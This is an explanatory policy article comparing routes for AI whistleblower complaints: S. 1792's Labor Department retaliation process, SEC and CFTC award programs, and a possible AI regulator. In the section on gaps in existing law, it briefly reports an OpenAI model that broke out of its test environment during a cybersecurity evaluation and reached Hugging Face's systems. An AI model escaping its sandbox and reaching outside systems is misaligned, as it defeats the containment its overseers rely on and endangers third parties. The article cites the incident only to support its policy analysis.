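# Where AI Whistleblower Complaints Should Go: the Labor Department, Award Programs or an AI Regulator

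## Two kinds of complaint, and what the AI bill does with each

A whistleblower is a person who reports wrongdoing or danger inside an organization to someone with the power to act on it. US law has protected some whistleblowers from punishment for decades, but no federal statute specifically protects people who work on artificial intelligence. The main attempt to change that is the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, or S. 1792, which Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced in May 2025 with five colleagues from both parties. It would let workers complain to the Department of Labor if their employer punished them for a report. Other reformers want AI to have a program like those of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), two financial regulators that pay people for useful information. Still others want reports to go to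 an office whose staff understand AI models.

The Labor Department, award programs and an AI regulator need not be rival options, because a whistleblower can have two different kinds of complaint. A *retaliation complaint* is a worker's claim that an employer punished them for reporting, made to get a remedy such as their job back or lost pay. A *tip* is information about the wrongdoing or danger itself, given to an authority to prompt action.

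A recent dispute at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, shows how different the two kinds of complaint can be. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. The company says her departure had nothing to do with those objections and accuses her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. An investigator can use emails, dates and witnesses to examine OpenAI's motive for firing her, but establishing that motive would not settle whether the product put children at risk. A worker who has not been punished can complain only about the product.

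A worker who takes the Labor Department route files a complaint with the Secretary of Labor about retaliation by their employer. The department's Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) currently investigates these complaints. An award program pays a whistleblower a share of the money that an agency collects because of their tip. One statute can provide both retaliation remedies and awards. The Dodd-Frank Act, the financial reform that followed the 2008 crisis, gives workers who suffer retaliation reinstatement and double back pay, and it also created the SEC's award program. That program had paid more than $2.2 billion to more than 444 people by mid-2025, according to *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025).

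### Why existing law fits AI badly

Congress has built whistleblower protection one sector at a time. Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* traces the sequence from nuclear energy in 1978 to the federal government in 1989 and then the airlines. A private employee outside the listed sectors usually has to report a particular kind of violation to be protected. Federal employees are also protected when they report a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, whether or not anyone broke a law. Railroad workers have a comparable protection when they report hazardous conditions.

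Someone at a private AI company has neither. Bullock and Arnold regard California's general whistleblower statute as the most important existing protection for staff at the companies that build the most capable models, and it covers only reports of lawbreaking. (California has since passed SB 53, which reaches some lawful dangers, but only catastrophic ones.)

Bullock and Arnold give a hypothetical example of a complaint that the law may not protect. A company trains a new model, and a routine internal test shows that a user can, with some effort, get it to plan and carry out devastating cyberattacks. With competitors about to release their own models, the company adds safeguards that its own employees think anyone could get around, misdescribes the test results in public, and releases the model. A creative prosecutor might find a charge that holds up after a disaster, but before one it is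 very uncertain whether the company has broken the law. An employee who confidentially sends the test results to a government agency may therefore have no recourse if the company fires them.

By 2026 the example was no longer far-fetched. Sayidali and colleagues cite an OpenAI model that broke out of its test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It is unclear whether any current law would have protected an employee who foresaw this and warned a government body.

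Contracts and pay add to the problem. When Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, left OpenAI in 2024, the company was pressing departing staff to sign agreements never to criticize it, even on the basis of public facts, or lose equity that had already vested. Kokotajlo refused to sign, accepting that he might lose nearly $2 million. After press coverage, OpenAI apologized and promised not to enforce the terms. In June 2024, Kokotajlo and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained of broad confidentiality agreements and of whistleblower laws that cover only illegal conduct.

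OpenAI set the penalty for speaking out before Kokotajlo had reported anything, so it had not punished him for a report and he had no grounds for a retaliation complaint. His position was not unusual for the industry. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali et al., 2026) cites self-reported figures that put median pay for engineers at Anthropic, another leading developer, at about $557,000 a year, with 44 to 57 percent of it in equity. Shares in a private company are hard to sell unless the company arranges a sale, so the employer keeps a hold over staff long after the shares have vested. Confidentiality agreements can deter people even when no court would enforce them. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in March 2026 that employees often stay quiet because they do not know the agreements are unenforceable.

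### What S. 1792 covers

The bill protects employees and independent contractors, both current and former. It defines an "employer" as anyone in commerce who pays one of these people for work. That isn't limited to AI developers, so a hospital or bank that uses an AI system would also count. Because the definition requires payment, an academic who tests a model for free has no employer under the bill. If an outside testing organization pays an evaluator, the employer is that organization, not the company whose model is being tested.

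A worker could report three kinds of thing. The first two are what S. 1792 calls an "AI violation":

- any violation of federal law, including regulations, that relates to the development, deployment or use of AI or occurs in the course of it;
- a "failure to appropriately respond" to a "substantial and specific danger" from AI, whether the threat is to national security, to people's health or to the safety of the public;
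- an "AI security vulnerability", meaning a lapse in security that could let someone, including a foreign entity, acquire "emerging" AI technology by theft or other means. "Emerging" technology is technology at or above the state of the art at the time of the lapse, so a hole in the security around an outdated model might not count.

In each case it is enough that the worker *reasonably believes* the conduct fits the definition.

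The second item is the reason the bill exists, and its wording has drawn the sharpest criticism, which comes from people who want the bill to pass. The phrase "substantial and specific danger" comes from the federal employees' statute and has three decades of case law behind it. The preceding words, about a failure to respond appropriately, have no precedent in federal whistleblower law. Gitau and colleagues argue that these words double the worker's burden, because the worker must show both a danger and an inadequate response. They argue that the words also give the employer a defense, because almost any company can point to *some* response.

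The first half of that seems a little too strong. Under the reasonable-belief standard, the worker would not have to prove that the response was inadequate, only that it was reasonable to think so. But the standard may not protect an engineer who discovers a danger in the morning and tells a manager or a regulator the same afternoon, before the company has failed to do anything. On a strict reading, the fastest and most useful reports would have the weakest claim to protection, unless they also concern a legal violation or a security vulnerability. Deleting the phrase, as Gitau and colleagues propose, would remove the problem.

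To count as a protected disclosure, which an employer may not legally punish, a report must also go to the right recipient. Outside the company, the bill lists the "appropriate regulatory official", the Attorney General, a regulatory or law enforcement agency, and any member or committee of Congress. Inside the company, the worker may report to a supervisor, or to a colleague who the worker reasonably believes has authority to investigate or deal with the problem. The bill also protects testifying or helping in an official investigation. The list does not include journalists, watchdog groups or the general public. Bullock and Arnold defend that limit as a way to keep trade secrets from leaking to competitors under the guise of whistleblowing.

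S. 1792 lists many people to whom a worker may safely send a tip, but it provides no receiving office, meaning a government body whose job is to take in tips, assess them, and act on them or refer them elsewhere. The bill mentions an "appropriate" official without naming the official or an agency. An employee could write to the Attorney General, a financial regulator or a senator, and the bill would not require any of them to investigate or even reply. The only complaints it requires an official to decide are those about retaliation, which go to the Secretary of Labor. If the Secretary doesn't decide within 180 days, the worker may go to federal court. The bill also offers no award for tips, so a worker who sends in an accurate and important one and suffers no retaliation receives nothing.

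This may well be deliberate. Bullock and Arnold see the bill's light burden as an advantage, because a company can comply simply by not retaliating. Grassley has described whistleblowers as a way for Congress to keep pace with the industry, which suggests he expects many of the tips to go to Congress.

The bill's rights cannot be signed away, so an agreement like OpenAI's could not have removed Kokotajlo's protection for a report to Congress or a regulator. But he wanted to warn the public, and the bill does not protect disclosures to the public. It also does not protect refusing to sign an exit agreement, so he probably could not have recovered the equity on that ground.

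### Where the bill stands, and who wants it changed

S. 1792 has not moved since May 15, 2025, when the Senate referred it to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions (U.S. Senate, 2025). The House sent the companion bill, H.R. 3460, to its Committee on Education and Workforce the same day (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025). Both committees deal with employment, which fits a bill about how employers treat workers. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Ted Lieu, a Democrat, both from California, introduced the House version. In early 2026, the legislation tracker BillTrack50 listed eight sponsors for it and no action after the referral. *The Future of AI Regulation*, Smulison's article for the National Whistleblower Center, describes both bills as still pending.

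The protections had a better chance in 2026 as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense policy bill that Congress almost always passes. In June, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, proposed a nearly identical version as an amendment to that bill. The defense bill then ran into trouble over the war in Iran. The House passed its version 216 to 212 in July (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*). The Senate's version never reached the floor, after a vote of 50 to 46. In September, the Project On Government Oversight (POGO) noted that the Senate might negotiate with the House using only its committee's text. The amendment would then get no floor vote, and its sponsors would need the negotiators to add it.

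*Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military* (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026) reports that Senate Majority Leader John Thune took a first procedural step on December 3 toward a year-end package combining the defense bill with government funding. Thune had not yet released the text of a deal, so it was unclear whether the amendment would be included. If the protections do not pass before the new Congress convenes in January 2027, S. 1792 and H.R. 3460 will lapse and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

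A third proposal, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, is a discussion draft that Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released in June 2026. It has a section on "anti-retaliation protection for AI whistleblowers" next to its rules on transparency and outside audits. The draft would also override state laws on AI model development for three years, according to Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). Three newer proposals would create a federal AI regulator in the Commerce Department and leave stronger state laws in place, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*.

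S. 1792 has broad support. *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Office of Senator Chris Coons, 2025) lists its first endorsers, including the National Whistleblower Center, the Government Accountability Project, and AI policy groups such as Encode AI and Americans for Responsible Innovation. In 2025, the Office of Senator Chuck Grassley also announced a letter of support from 22 organizations, including the Center for Democracy & Technology and the National Employment Law Project. In June 2025, Bullock and Arnold saw no substantial pushback from industry but warned that it might still come.

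The most detailed requests for changes come from Gitau and colleagues, who write for the AI Whistleblower Initiative and the Center for AI Risk Management and Alignment, two nonprofits that back the bill. Besides deleting the "failure to appropriately respond" wording, they want it to:

- cover violations of state AI law, and let workers report them to state regulators;
- protect outside evaluators who have access to a company's systems under a written agreement;
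- count equity expressly as part of lost pay, and treat interference with a worker's visa as retaliation;
- presume retaliation when punishment follows a report within 90 days;
- fine companies up to 1 percent of worldwide annual revenue for each violation, and add criminal penalties for individuals;
- ban agreements that discourage reporting, as SEC Rule 21F-17 does in finance;
- protect going public when other channels have failed or the danger is imminent.

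Several of these would have helped Kokotajlo, most of all the ban on silencing agreements. The list does not include an office to receive complaints or an award program. Even the supporters who demand the most of the bill have focused on what happens to the worker and who may hear the report, and have not said what the government should do after hearing it.

How useful a route is, to the worker or to everyone else, depends largely on *expertise*, *speed* and the *incentive to come forward*. The people who receive a report need enough expertise to tell a real danger from a misunderstanding. An investigator who is good at finding out why a manager fired someone may not know what a failed safety test implies. Speed has to be judged separately for the two kinds of complaint, because a worker without a salary needs a decision before the savings run out, while a tip about a model is most useful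 before the company releases it, which may be only weeks away. The incentive to come forward is what a person deciding whether to speak can expect to gain or lose. Kokotajlo risked losing nearly $2 million, and he had to weigh that before any agency had a complaint to consider.

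## How a retaliation complaint moves through the Labor Department

For retaliation complaints, S. 1792 adopts the procedure in section 42121(b) of title 49 of the US Code, which Congress wrote in 2000 for airline workers who report safety violations. Sarbanes-Oxley, the corporate fraud law passed after Enron collapsed, uses the same procedure, so there are more than twenty years of cases on how it works for office staff.

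Suppose S. 1792 is law and, as in Bullock and Arnold's example, a company is about to release a model that can carry out cyberattacks. In February a researcher there sends the test results to a federal agency. On March 1 the company fires her, saying her work was careless.

### Filing and investigation

The researcher probably has 90 days to complain to the Labor Department. S. 1792, the bill before the U.S. Senate, sets no deadline for that complaint, so the 90-day limit in the aviation law would probably apply. The text of that law is on OSHA's *Wendell H. Ford Aviation Investment and Reform Act for the 21st Century* page. The limit is easy to miss because the bill's own deadlines are much longer. They give a worker six years from the retaliation, or three years from learning the key facts, with an outer limit of ten years. But those deadlines apply only to lawsuits, and a worker must complain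 to the Labor Department before suing. If the researcher spent four months negotiating with the company over her shares, she would probably lose the right to do either. Congress doubled the Sarbanes-Oxley limit to 180 days in 2010, and the sponsors of S. 1792 could set the same limit by adding one sentence to the bill.

Say she files on April 1. The department must then send her allegations and the substance of her evidence to the company and anyone else she has named, so she cannot complain anonymously. If the department finds her complaint frivolous, it can make her pay at most $1,000 toward the company's legal fees.

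Investigators look into a complaint only if the researcher makes a *prima facie* case, meaning that the facts she alleges, if true, suggest that her report contributed to her firing. Even then, the company can prevent an investigation by showing, with strong evidence, that it would have fired her anyway. Otherwise, investigators ask the company for a written position, let the researcher respond, interview witnesses and read documents. This description comes from *Proposed Changes to DOL's Administration of Whistleblower Protections* by Conn Maciel Carey, a law firm that advises employers.

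The department has 60 days to investigate and issue findings. If it finds reasonable cause to believe that the company retaliated, it must also issue a preliminary order giving the researcher her job back. The company has 30 days to object and ask for a hearing, but an objection does not suspend her reinstatement.

In principle, this is the most valuable step for someone living on savings, because she could be back at work in June, long before the case ends. Enforcing the order is harder. The passages of section 42121(b) that let a court compel an employer to obey refer to final orders. In *Bechtel v. Competitive Technologies* (2006), a federal appeals court declined to enforce a preliminary order under Sarbanes-Oxley, although the judges in the majority gave different reasons.

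### What each side has to prove

The researcher must show that her report was a "contributing factor" in the firing, though it can be a minor one. If she does, the company can win only with "clear and convincing" evidence that it would have fired her even without the report. That standard is much harder to meet than the usual civil standard of more likely than not.

The Supreme Court explained how the two burdens fit together in *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024), a Sarbanes-Oxley case. Trevor Murray wrote research for the bank's clients and told his supervisor that colleagues were pressing him to slant it. UBS fired him soon afterwards, and a jury found for Murray. An appeals court threw out the verdict because the trial judge had not required the jury to find that UBS acted with retaliatory intent. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, holding that a worker has to prove that the report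 contributed to the firing, but not that the employer meant to retaliate. In February 2025 the appeals court threw out the verdict again because the judge had let jurors count anything that "tended to affect" the decision as having contributed to it.

The company could therefore have had a real complaint about the AI researcher's work and still lose. Suppose her manager was unhappy with several errors, but an email shows that he decided to fire her only after she reported to the agency, and because of that report. She has met her burden of proof. The company would then need to show that it would almost certainly have fired her for the errors alone, which would be hard if a colleague who made similar mistakes kept his job.

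S. 1792 applies these burdens to complaints before the Secretary of Labor but, unlike Sarbanes-Oxley, does not expressly apply them to lawsuits. In a lawsuit, a court might read the bill's phrase "because of" to require that the report was decisive, as courts have read similar words in several other employment laws. The researcher would have a good argument that Congress meant one standard for both, but the court might not accept it.

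### Hearings, appeals and the kick-out right

If either side objects to the findings, the case goes to a Labor Department administrative law judge, who hears the evidence afresh without deferring to the investigator. The Department of Labor's *29 CFR Part 1992 (AMLA Interim Final Rule)* (2025) sets out the same arrangement for people who report money laundering. The losing side can appeal to the department's Administrative Review Board, and the Secretary can review the Board's decision. OSHA tells aviation workers that the case can then go to a federal court of appeals.

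If the Secretary has not made a *final* decision within 180 days of the researcher's complaint, and she has not caused the delay in bad faith, she can use her kick-out right to take the case to a federal district court, where she can have a jury. If she filed on April 1, she could sue from late September. A contract requiring arbitration cannot stop her, which Sayidali and colleagues count among the bill's strengths.

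The department can rarely finish a contested case in that time. The statute allows 60 days for the investigation, 30 for objections and 120 for a final order after the hearing, a total of 210 days, not counting the hearing itself. In practice, the kick-out right therefore works as a six-month waiting period before a lawsuit. But she loses that right if OSHA dismisses her complaint in June and she doesn't object within 30 days, because the dismissal then becomes final and no court can review it.

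### What she could win

Under S. 1792, a researcher who wins gets her job back with the seniority she would have had, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensation for other losses, including legal fees. Sarbanes-Oxley also provides reinstatement and compensation but does not double back pay. S. 1792's double back pay and long deadlines for lawsuits resemble those in the Dodd-Frank Act.

The bill never mentions equity, so it is unclear whether these remedies cover it. Suppose the researcher earned $560,000 a year, half of it in equity, and is out of work for two years. Twice her lost salary comes to about $1.1 million. If a judge treats the shares that would have vested in that time as back pay, they double as well, and the total is about $2.2 million. If the shares count as ordinary compensation, the total is about $1.7 million, and if the judge thinks them too speculative to count,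 it stays at $1.1 million. These figures ignore interest and anything she earned elsewhere. The bill also gives no date for valuing shares, which matters because a private company's share price may change several times before judgment.

"Back pay" poorly describes vested shares that a company cancels, because the employee has already earned them. But the bill forbids retaliation in the terms of "post-employment", which should cover a company that takes back a former employee's shares, or shuts her out of a share sale, because she wrote to a regulator. It also allows "any other appropriate remedy", which a judge could use to order the company to restore the shares. So there is a reasonable case that the remedies cover forfeited equity, provided the company took it because of a protected disclosure. An employee deciding whether to speak would want more certainty, so the proposal by Gitau and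 colleagues to name equity in the bill seems worth adopting.

### How often workers win, and how long it takes

OSHA made 803 determinations in Sarbanes-Oxley cases in fiscal years 2018 to 2023. It found merit in 9 complaints and dismissed 466. Another 156 ended in settlements, workers withdrew 83, and workers took 89 to court under the kick-out right. There are no newer figures for individual statutes, as fiscal 2023 was still the latest year on OSHA's data page in May 2026.

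A merit rate of about 1 percent does not by itself show that OSHA decides badly. The rate was also about 1 percent across all the statutes OSHA enforces (203 of 19,003 determinations). Many of the strongest complaints never become merit findings, because a company that expects to lose has good reason to settle before OSHA issues findings, and a worker with a strong case and a good lawyer may prefer a jury. Other complaints fail because the worker filed late or the statute does not cover the job. Finding out whether OSHA dismisses good cases would require re-examining a sample of dismissals or checking how often judges reach the opposite result after a fresh hearing.

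About a fifth of the Sarbanes-Oxley complainants had a positive outcome, which by OSHA's definition includes a settlement. The tables do not record how much they received. OSHA orders preliminary reinstatement only when it finds merit in a complaint, so at most nine people could have received such an order at this stage in six years.

OSHA's whistleblower program is small, with 114 staff in 2026, down from 145 in 2023, according to the agency's *FY 2027 Congressional Budget Justification*. In fiscal 2025, OSHA received 14,125 whistleblower complaints and docketed 3,352 of them for investigation. Special teams for the oldest cases helped cut the average age of a pending investigation from 184 days to 151 that year. The improvement may not last. OSHA plans to complete 2,574 investigations in 2026, about a fifth fewer than the year before, and its target for the average age is 260 days.

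The Department of Labor's *FY 2027 Congressional Budget Justification* has figures for the later stages.

| Stage | Time the law allows | Fiscal 2025 | Projected for fiscal 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigation | 60 days | Average open case 151 days old | 185 days |
| Administrative law judge | No fixed limit for the hearing | 14 months pending | 22 months |
| Administrative Review Board | Final order due 120 days after the hearing | 8.8 months | 12 months |

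The figures in the 2025 column, plus a month for objections, add up to about two and a half years. This total is only a rough guide because the figures measure different things. The 151 days are the age of investigations that were still open. If every investigation took equally long, open ones would be half finished on average, so a full investigation would take about 300 days. The 14 months appear to measure backlog. In a category that mixes whistleblower complaints with other matters, judges had 725 cases pending and had closed 631 that year. At that pace, they would need about 14 months to clear those pending cases. The Board's figure does measure processing time, but only for the few cases that reach it (it received 94 in 2025), and those are probably more heavily contested than most.

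A researcher who took her case all the way through the department would probably wait two to four years for it to finish. If she went to court after 180 days, she could have a jury, but the result wouldn't necessarily be quick. UBS fired Murray in 2012, a jury heard the case in 2017, and courts were still reviewing the verdict in 2025.

### Who would handle an AI case

The researcher's complaint might never reach OSHA. OSHA enforces the whistleblower provisions of 25 statutes, but the administration's fiscal 2027 budget proposal would leave it with only section 11(c) of the Occupational Safety and Health Act, which protects people who report workplace hazards. The other 24, including Sarbanes-Oxley and the aviation law, would move to a new Office of Civil Rights elsewhere in the Labor Department, along with 38 of the 114 staff. S. 1792 assigns complaints to the Secretary of Labor without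 naming OSHA, so AI cases would presumably go to the new office too.

The department argues that OSHA's other duties have slowed its work on section 11(c), and that a separate office could more easily hire investigators who know particular fields, such as finance. Richard Miller, a former labor policy director for House Democrats, said in Bloomberg Law's *Trump's DOL Civil Rights Office Plan Sparks Efficiency Concerns* (2026) that with so little money "those other cases are going to rot". About 30 percent of complaints fall under the 24 statutes and a third of the staff would move with them, so the split of staff does not look unfair by itself. The larger risk may be distraction, because the new office would also handle discrimination complaints from the department's own employees and check how federal contractors treat veterans and disabled workers, and the department plans to train staff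 to work across all of these programs.

Labor lawyers told Bloomberg Law that the Secretary can reassign the 24 statutes without legislation, so Congress may have less say than usual. Senator Patty Murray, the senior Democrat on the Appropriations Committee, promised in the spring to throw the whole budget "in the trash", and lawmakers were still negotiating government funding in early December 2026. They could refuse to fund the new office, but that alone might not stop the Secretary from moving the work.

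Whichever office gets the case, its investigators are unlikely to know much about AI, but the usual reply is that they don't need to. OSHA's *Partner Agencies* describes how OSHA handles the retaliation while another agency enforces the underlying law: the SEC for Sarbanes-Oxley, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) for the aviation law, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Energy Department for nuclear power. An investigator can work out why an airline fired a mechanic without knowing how to inspect an engine. Under S. 1792 the investigator's job is easier still, because the researcher only has to have *reasonably believed* that the model was dangerous.

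That reply is mostly right about motive, though it understates how technical an AI case could get. To decide whether the researcher's belief was reasonable, the investigator needs some understanding of what a failed cyberattack test implies and what response would be adequate. Someone also has to judge whether her work was careless, as the company claims. The Labor Department itself concedes that specialized knowledge matters when it argues that the new office should hire people with expertise in specific statutes.

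The reply fails more seriously in addressing the danger itself, because OSHA has no partner agency for AI. OSHA's list pairs each of 24 laws with at least one agency, but it includes no AI law or AI regulator. Under the aviation law, the Labor Department must notify the FAA of every complaint, and the FAA can fine a company that disobeys a final order. S. 1792 borrows that procedure but gives no agency the FAA's role. It requires notice only to the people and companies named in the complaint. Sarbanes-Oxley does not require notice to a regulator either, but the department's rules have OSHA send those complaints to the SEC. The department could write a similar rule for AI complaints if there were an agency to receive them.

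The company would therefore learn exactly what the researcher had alleged, but no safety regulator would have to be told. If the company settled with her in July, the Labor Department would close the file, and no official would have had a duty to find out whether the model could do what her tests showed.

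## How SEC and CFTC awards work, and whether they would work for AI

The SEC and CFTC programs reward people for information that a Labor Department case can leave unexamined. Congress created both programs in the 2010 Dodd-Frank Act, on nearly identical terms. A person who voluntarily gives the agency original information about a violation can receive 10 to 30 percent of the money it collects if the information leads to a successful case with sanctions above $1 million. Both employees and outsiders can qualify.

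### From a tip to a payment

An accountant who finds that her company has been recording fake sales can send the SEC her evidence under her own name or, unlike a worker with a retaliation complaint, anonymously through a lawyer. If she files anonymously, she doesn't have to identify herself to the SEC until it is ready to pay her.

A whistleblower's information is original if it comes from her own knowledge or analysis and the SEC does not already have it. It is voluntary if she sends it before investigators ask her about the subject. Investigators must also have used it. According to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), one reason for refusing awards is that the tips never reached the enforcement staff.

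If the SEC wins more than $1 million from the company, it posts a public notice, and the accountant has 90 days to claim an award. Staff propose a higher percentage if her information was important, she helped the investigation, or she also used the company's own reporting system. They propose a lower one if she took part in the fraud or waited too long to report it. In fiscal 2025, the SEC cut eight awards for delay and four for involvement in the misconduct. Since late 2020 it has presumed that a whistleblower with a clean record gets the full 30 percent when that comes to $5 million or less. The CFTC's *Whistleblower Award Determination* (2026) proposed the same presumption, which the agency expected to cover about 82 percent of successful claims. The CFTC has since approved the final rule, according to Newsroom America.

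An award is a percentage of what the agency collects, which may be much less than what it orders the company to pay. In one 2025 case, the SEC credited a whistleblower with explaining complicated transactions and saving its staff a lot of time, but paid nothing because it had not collected anything yet.

Each agency pays awards from a fund that takes in some of the sanctions collected from wrongdoers. The SEC's fund held about $319 million at the end of fiscal 2025, and the SEC can top it up when the balance falls below $300 million. The CFTC's threshold is $100 million, and its fund also pays for the whistleblower office and customer education.

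### How many people get paid, and when

The SEC received about 24,980 tips in fiscal 2024 and 27,000 in fiscal 2025. Two people sent more than 14,000 of the tips in 2024 and about 12,000 in 2025. Excluding those, tips rose from about 11,000 to 15,000. The CFTC received 1,697 tips in fiscal 2025, slightly fewer than the year before, according to Whistleblower Network News' *CFTC Whistleblower Awards See Significant Decline in FY2025*.

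| Awards | Fiscal 2024 | Fiscal 2025 | Fiscal 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEC | $255 million to 47 people | $60 million to 48 people | $158 million to 65 people |
| CFTC | $42 million to 12 people | $4.6 million in 2 awards | Over $150 million in 10 awards, July to September alone |

The SEC's 2026 figures come from *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026* (Smoak, 2026). The totals vary widely from year to year because a few cases dominate them. The law firm Phillips & Cohen notes that two whistleblowers shared about $98 million of the SEC's 2024 total.

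The SEC makes roughly one award for every 230 to 310 tips, excluding tips from the two prolific senders. This comparison is loose because each year's awards go to people who sent tips years earlier. Among people who claimed an award, the SEC refused 275 in fiscal 2025 and paid 48.

Successful CFTC claimants have waited more than two and a half years on average between the deadline for claims and the final order. That wait follows the investigation and the enforcement case, which can themselves take years, so a fired researcher could not plan to live on an award. The CFTC concedes that the delay could discourage people from reporting. Staffing is unlikely to shorten waits at the SEC, which lost 17 percent of its headcount during fiscal 2025, according to Outten & Golden (2026), another law firm.

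The money available for future awards may also be shrinking. The SEC obtained $1.095 billion in monetary relief in fiscal 2026, including $343 million in civil penalties (SEC, 2026). The 2024 total was $8.2 billion, though more than half came from a single cryptocurrency case.

### Retaliation claims and silencing agreements

Dodd-Frank's retaliation claim is separate from the award, and a worker can take it straight to federal court. But in *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court unanimously held that Dodd-Frank's protection covers only people who have reported to the SEC. Paul Somers, a vice president at a real estate company, had told senior managers about suspected securities violations, and the company fired him before he told the SEC. Sarbanes-Oxley still protects workers who report only internally, and they bring their retaliation complaints to the Labor Department.

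The ruling made it riskier for employees to report a problem only to their boss. The SEC received a record number of tips that year, and Crowell & Moring's *SEC Whistleblower Office Reports Record Numbers for FY2018* (2018) attributes part of the increase to the decision. S. 1792 protects AI workers who tell only a supervisor. An AI award law that copied Dodd-Frank's definition of a whistleblower would lack that protection, and would push engineers to write to the government before telling colleagues who could fix the problem quickly.

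SEC Rule 21F-17 forbids anyone to impede a person from communicating with the SEC about a possible securities violation, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The SEC can punish a company for the wording of an agreement even if the agreement never silenced anyone. It brought a record number of cases under the rule in fiscal 2024, as Sayidali and colleagues note, and one ended in an $18 million penalty. The rule also applies to private companies. In 2023, the energy company Monolith Resources paid $225,000 over exit agreements in which staff gave up their right to a whistleblower award.

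### What AI employees can already take to the SEC

Whistleblowers from OpenAI invoked that rule in a July 2024 letter to the SEC's chair, which *The Washington Post* reported. They alleged that OpenAI's agreements made staff waive their right to whistleblower awards and seek the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities. They asked the SEC to fine OpenAI for each improper agreement. OpenAI replied that its policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures. Because the complaint was about contracts, the whistleblowers did not have to show that any model was dangerous.

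To report a dangerous model to the SEC, an employee has to connect the danger to investors. Securities fraud law covers private companies when they sell shares, and AI companies have raised a lot of money that way. In Bullock and Arnold's example, the company misdescribes its safety tests in public. If it made the same claims to investors while raising money, and the truth would have mattered to them, the researcher might have a strong tip. Employees of public companies such as Alphabet, Google's parent, have more to report, because these companies must also file regular disclosures about their business and its risks.

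But a company can endanger the public without deceiving its investors. It might tell them that its new model could help hackers and that it plans to release the model anyway. The SEC would then have no fraud to pursue. The CFTC would be even less help, since it regulates futures and other derivatives.

The main obstacle to paying for AI tips is that awards are a share of sanctions, and there is no sanction if a company has broken no law. S. 1792 would not change that, because it would protect people who report lawful dangers without making those dangers illegal.

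Awards would work better where a law already exists. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) suggests using them to enforce export controls on AI chips, which smugglers have been evading since 2022. Congress could also create new violations. *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes that developers of the most capable models get a regulator's approval before training them and again before releasing them, much as aircraft makers do. It notes that a regulator would struggle to detect a company using an unapproved model internally, as some might. An employee would probably know, and the violation could carry a fine large enough to pay for an award.

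### Do awards bring people forward?

To learn what motivates whistleblowers, Beri and Baker studied 30 of them, chosen at random from lists of well-known cases from 1978 to 2020. At least 87 percent seem to have acted partly for moral reasons, and a third partly out of a grudge. Money was a motive for 27 percent. Between 57 and 67 percent faced retaliation, a range that reflects gaps in the records.

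This sample cannot show whether awards cause people to report, because everyone in it reported, and successfully enough to become famous. Measuring the effect of money would also require data on people who saw wrongdoing and kept quiet, and a comparison between those who could have earned an award and those who could not. Only four of the 30 used a legal process that might have paid them, so an award could well have motivated more than 27 percent of people in their position. The 87 percent figure also doesn't show that conscience is enough, because the sample leaves out people who felt they should report but kept quiet to protect their income.

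Beri and Baker cite a 2023 review by Wallmeier, which found that rewards made participants in experiments more likely to report wrongdoing. However, the stakes in such experiments are usually small, and participants don't risk their careers. Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021) studied real cases under the False Claims Act, which lets people sue companies that defraud the government and keep part of the proceeds. They found that stronger financial incentives led to more lawsuits. The government joined a larger share of them, and a larger share ended in settlements, so the additional cases do not seem to have been weaker. This is the best evidence here for awards, although every case alleged a violation.

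The American programs did not persuade British financial regulators. In July 2014 the Financial Conduct Authority and the Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority told Parliament they had seen no evidence that rewards would increase the number or quality of reports. They worried that rewards would help only a few people, undermine companies' internal reporting systems and tempt some staff to entrap others. Britain has since moved toward rewards. In 2023 the competition authority raised its maximum payment for information about cartels from £100,000 to £250,000, and in late 2025 the tax authority began offering 15 to 30 percent of the tax it recovers in large cases. The financial regulators had a point that rewards help few people, but the False Claims Act results weaken their claim about the quality of reports.

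Rewards can also attract false tips. Beri and Baker argue that the number of false tips matters less than how often they succeed. They draw on a 2016 economic model by Givati, in which a company has less reason to obey the law if it expects fines either way. The SEC has coped with about 26,000 tips from two people in two years, which supports their argument. But SEC staff can check many tips against bank records and company filings. Checking a claim about what an AI model can do may require rerunning the tests, which takes access to the model and the skill to test it.

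An offer of money might also weaken the moral motive for reporting by making the report feel like a sale, an effect called *crowding out*. Wallmeier found conflicting experimental evidence. In a 2010 study of 26 people who had reported drug companies, the leading motives were integrity, justice and altruism, even though the law offered them 15 to 25 percent of the money recovered. That is mildly reassuring, but the study included only people who had gone ahead with a report. If crowding out does happen, a small award may be the worst kind, because it could weaken the moral motive without covering what the person loses.

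### How large the sanction would have to be

In Givati's model, the best reward rises with the wrongdoer's gain from breaking the law and with what the whistleblower loses by reporting it. Both are large at a leading AI company. Beri and Baker therefore suggest paying more than the SEC's maximum of 30 percent unless the sanctions are very large.

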